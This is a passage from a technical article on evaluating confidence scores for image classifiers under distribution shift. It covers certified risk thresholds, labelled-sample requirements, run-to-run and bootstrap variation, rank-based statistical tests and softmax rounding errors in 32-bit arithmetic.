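With $c=0.9$ and $w=0.3$, the risk is 7.7% when the classifier misclassifies 20% of images and 25% when it misclassifies 50%. A team that sets its threshold on images from the old cameras therefore needs both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its confidence score to carry over to the new cameras.

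Averly and Chao's softmax threshold for the ResNet-50 shows a similar effect. Assuming the network has the usual 76% accuracy on the ordinary photographs used to set the threshold, about 17% of the predictions accepted on them would be wrong, compared with 41% on renditions.

Some recent work on guarantees under shift, such as the conformal prediction in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), gives guarantees for sets of classes, which don't limit the error rate among the single predictions that a system accepts.

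A team that can label some images from its new camera could also run the selection procedure again on them. This would give it a guarantee for that camera, as long as later images resemble the labelled ones. The difficulty is labelling enough images.

### How many labelled images a certificate needs

*ShiftGuard* gives some idea of that number, though only for clean CIFAR-10 images. Its ResNet-18 classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. The study compares softmax, entropy, the distance to the average features of the predicted class, and combinations of these scores. It fixes 21 candidate thresholds per score before using the calibration labels, so the thresholds don't depend on earlier results, and it corrects for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size.

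The table shows the share of test images that the system could accept with a certified risk of at most 5%.

| Confidence score | 250 labelled images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Distance | none | none | 62.0% |
| Softmax, entropy and distance | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 250 images, the combined score looks useless next to softmax, but with 1,000 it is only about four points behind, because the bound is wider with fewer images. Under the study's correction, a threshold can meet the 5% target with 250 images only if it accepts at least 171 of them with no failures, or at least 220 with one failure. A score that ranks a few mistakes too high can't meet this condition, however well it orders the rest.

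The certified bounds are also conservative. With 1,000 images, the softmax threshold accepted 845, of which 15 were failures. This is an error rate of 1.8%, while the certified bound was 4.0%. On the test set, 2.1% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

*ShiftGuard* states that its certificates assume i.i.d. data and do not extend to shifted images. Its code can apply corruptions, but the study didn't use them. Its suggestions for future work include fixing the thresholds on clean images and then testing them on corrupted ones.

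Even without a shift, these calculations require independent images. A thousand frames from a camera trap may show only a few hundred visits by animals, and a thousand tissue patches may come from three patients. The formula would then give a bound that is too low. A wildlife team can take the simple precaution of labelling one frame per burst, while a hospital would need images from many patients.

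### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training images can still differ, because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. The FD-Shifts averages come from five runs for most networks, but from ten for the convolutional network on Camelyon17, where results are volatile, and only two on BREEDS. The result tables don't show the spread across runs.

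If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and the results are roughly normal, a 95% interval around the average extends about $0.7s$ to each side with ten runs, $1.2s$ with five and $9s$ with two, because the spread is almost impossible to estimate from two runs. In the BREEDS results for i.i.d. images, the AURC (multiplied by 1,000) of the 12 scores ranges from 7.05 to 11.7, with plain softmax at 8.19. But in the separate table on rounding errors, plain softmax has an AURC of 12.84 on the same images, worse than all 12. That network may have had other settings too, but small differences between methods that use separately trained BREEDS networks are weak evidence that one method is better.

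Scores computed from the same networks are easier to compare because they share each network's accuracy, but some vary more than others between runs. Zhang and colleagues applied 20 such methods to the same three CIFAR-10 networks. On far new classes, a nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 93.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while ReAct averaged 90.4% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Softmax averaged 90.7%, so a single run, which is all the previous version of OpenOOD used, could have ranked ReAct above or below softmax.

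### Variation between test images

The result also depends somewhat on which images are in the test set. A bootstrap estimates how much it would vary, without new data. *ShiftGuard* draws 10,000 images at random with replacement from its 10,000 test images, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the difference between two scores' AUROC_f on this sample, and repeats this 2,000 times. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of these differences.

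Both scores have to be computed on the same sample each time, so that an unusually hard sample affects both and much of its effect cancels out in the difference. In *ShiftGuard*, combining softmax with entropy raised AUROC_f by 0.0005 over softmax alone, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0015, so the data don't show which is better. Adding distance to that combination lowered AUROC_f by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049.

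This interval applies to one trained network because the study trained only once. Repeating the training and drawing new bootstrap samples in each run would cover variation from both training and sampling. On Camelyon17, the bootstrap should also draw whole slides instead of individual patches, because patches from the same slide are correlated. With only ten slides from the new hospital, the intervals would probably be wide.

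### What average ranks hide

A benchmark with 12 scores has 66 pairs to compare. If all the scores were equally good, a test at the 5% level would still declare about three pairs different. The Friedman test therefore starts with a single question. It ranks the scores on each test set, averages the ranks, and checks whether the averages differ more than they would if every test set ordered the scores at random. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares the pairs. For $k$ scores and $N$ test sets, it requires two average ranks to differ by at least

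$$q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is about 3.27 for 12 scores at the 5% level.

With the six covariate shifts in FD-Shifts, the average ranks of two scores must differ by 6.8 places out of 12 to be significantly different by this test. Dropout softmax has the best average rank among the scores for convolutional networks, at 2.9. It is significantly better than only two of the other 11, the Deep Gamblers reservation (10.0) and DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence (11.2). Even this overstates the evidence, because two of the six test sets come from CIFAR-100 and are not really independent.

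Average ranks can also hide a serious failure. The table compares plain softmax with the dropout-averaged softmax of a Deep Gamblers network. Each cell gives the AURC that Jaeger and colleagues report, multiplied by 1,000, and the rank among the 12 scores. Tied scores receive the average of their ranks.

| Covariate shift | Plain softmax | Deep Gamblers network, dropout softmax |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 (4) | 72.7 (7) |
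| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 175 (6) | 167 (1) |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 143 (3) | 273 (11) |
| CIFAR-100, unseen subclasses | 230 (7) | 216 (1) |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 289 (7) | 268 (1) |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 93.0 (10) | 82.3 (4) |
| Average | 167 (6.2) | 180 (4.2) |

The Deep Gamblers network has a better average rank than plain softmax but a worse average AURC. It does modestly better on four of the six test sets, but its AURC at the new hospital is nearly twice as high. The average rank counts that result only as a difference of eight places on one test set. Averaging the AURC values isn't neutral either, because it gives more weight to test sets where every score has a high AURC. For a hospital, the Camelyon17 row is more useful than either average.

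Ranks also depend on which other scores are in the comparison. Five of the 12 scores here use dropout with ordinary training and often perform similarly, so a tiny improvement can move another score past several of them, while the same improvement elsewhere in the list may not change its rank.

### Rounded softmax values

More runs and more test images don't correct numerical errors, such as the ties that arise when a computer rounds high softmax probabilities to exactly 1.

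In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.00000006 away from it, so the softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit exceeds all the others by about 17. Two predictions with gaps of 18 and 30 therefore have the same confidence, even if only the first is wrong. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens at a gap of about 37.

The table shows what this did to the transformer's softmax score on i.i.d. images in Jaeger and colleagues' tests.

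| Dataset | Predictions rounded to 1 in 32-bit | AURC × 1,000, 32-bit | AURC × 1,000, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| BREEDS | 53% | 4.56 | 1.89 |
| SVHN | 47% | 8.76 | 5.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 14.95 | 14.23 |
| iWildCam | 15% | 177.8 | 177.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 15% | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The rounding error is large enough to change the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance (AURC 1.48) would beat softmax computed in 32-bit arithmetic but loses to softmax computed in 64-bit. On BREEDS, the maximum logit (3.49) would do the same. Neither score uses softmax, so this rounding doesn't affect them. On Camelyon17, the ties caused by rounding made no visible difference, probably because hardly any of the tied predictions were failures.

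Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect only on i.i.d. images. Networks are usually less confident on shifted images, so fewer of those confidence scores should round to 1. A benchmark that uses 32-bit arithmetic could therefore score softmax too low mainly on i.i.d. images, and the resulting change in softmax's rank between test sets would look like an effect of the shift.

Both remedies mentioned earlier, 64-bit precision and dividing the logits by a constant, have to come before the softmax. Converting the probabilities to 64-bit numbers afterwards does not restore the lost differences. With more than two classes, division can also reorder predictions that were not tied, so 64-bit precision is safer for testing the original softmax score.
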